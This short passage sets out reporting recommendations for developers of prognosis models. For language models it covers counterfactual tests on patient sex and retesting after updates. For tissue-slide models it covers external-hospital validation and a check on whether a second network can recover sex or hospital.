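A developer who offers a language model for prognosis should also report the model's version and the exact wording of the prompts. The report should give the average change in prognosis, with its sign, when a detail such as the patient's sex is altered, beside the change from a harmless edit of the same size. The developer has to repeat the test after every update, because the new version may respond differently. Tissue slides have no such field to alter, so the developer of a model that uses them can instead report how well it predicts survival in hospitals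 it was not trained on, and how accurately a second network can identify the patient's sex or hospital from the same slides.
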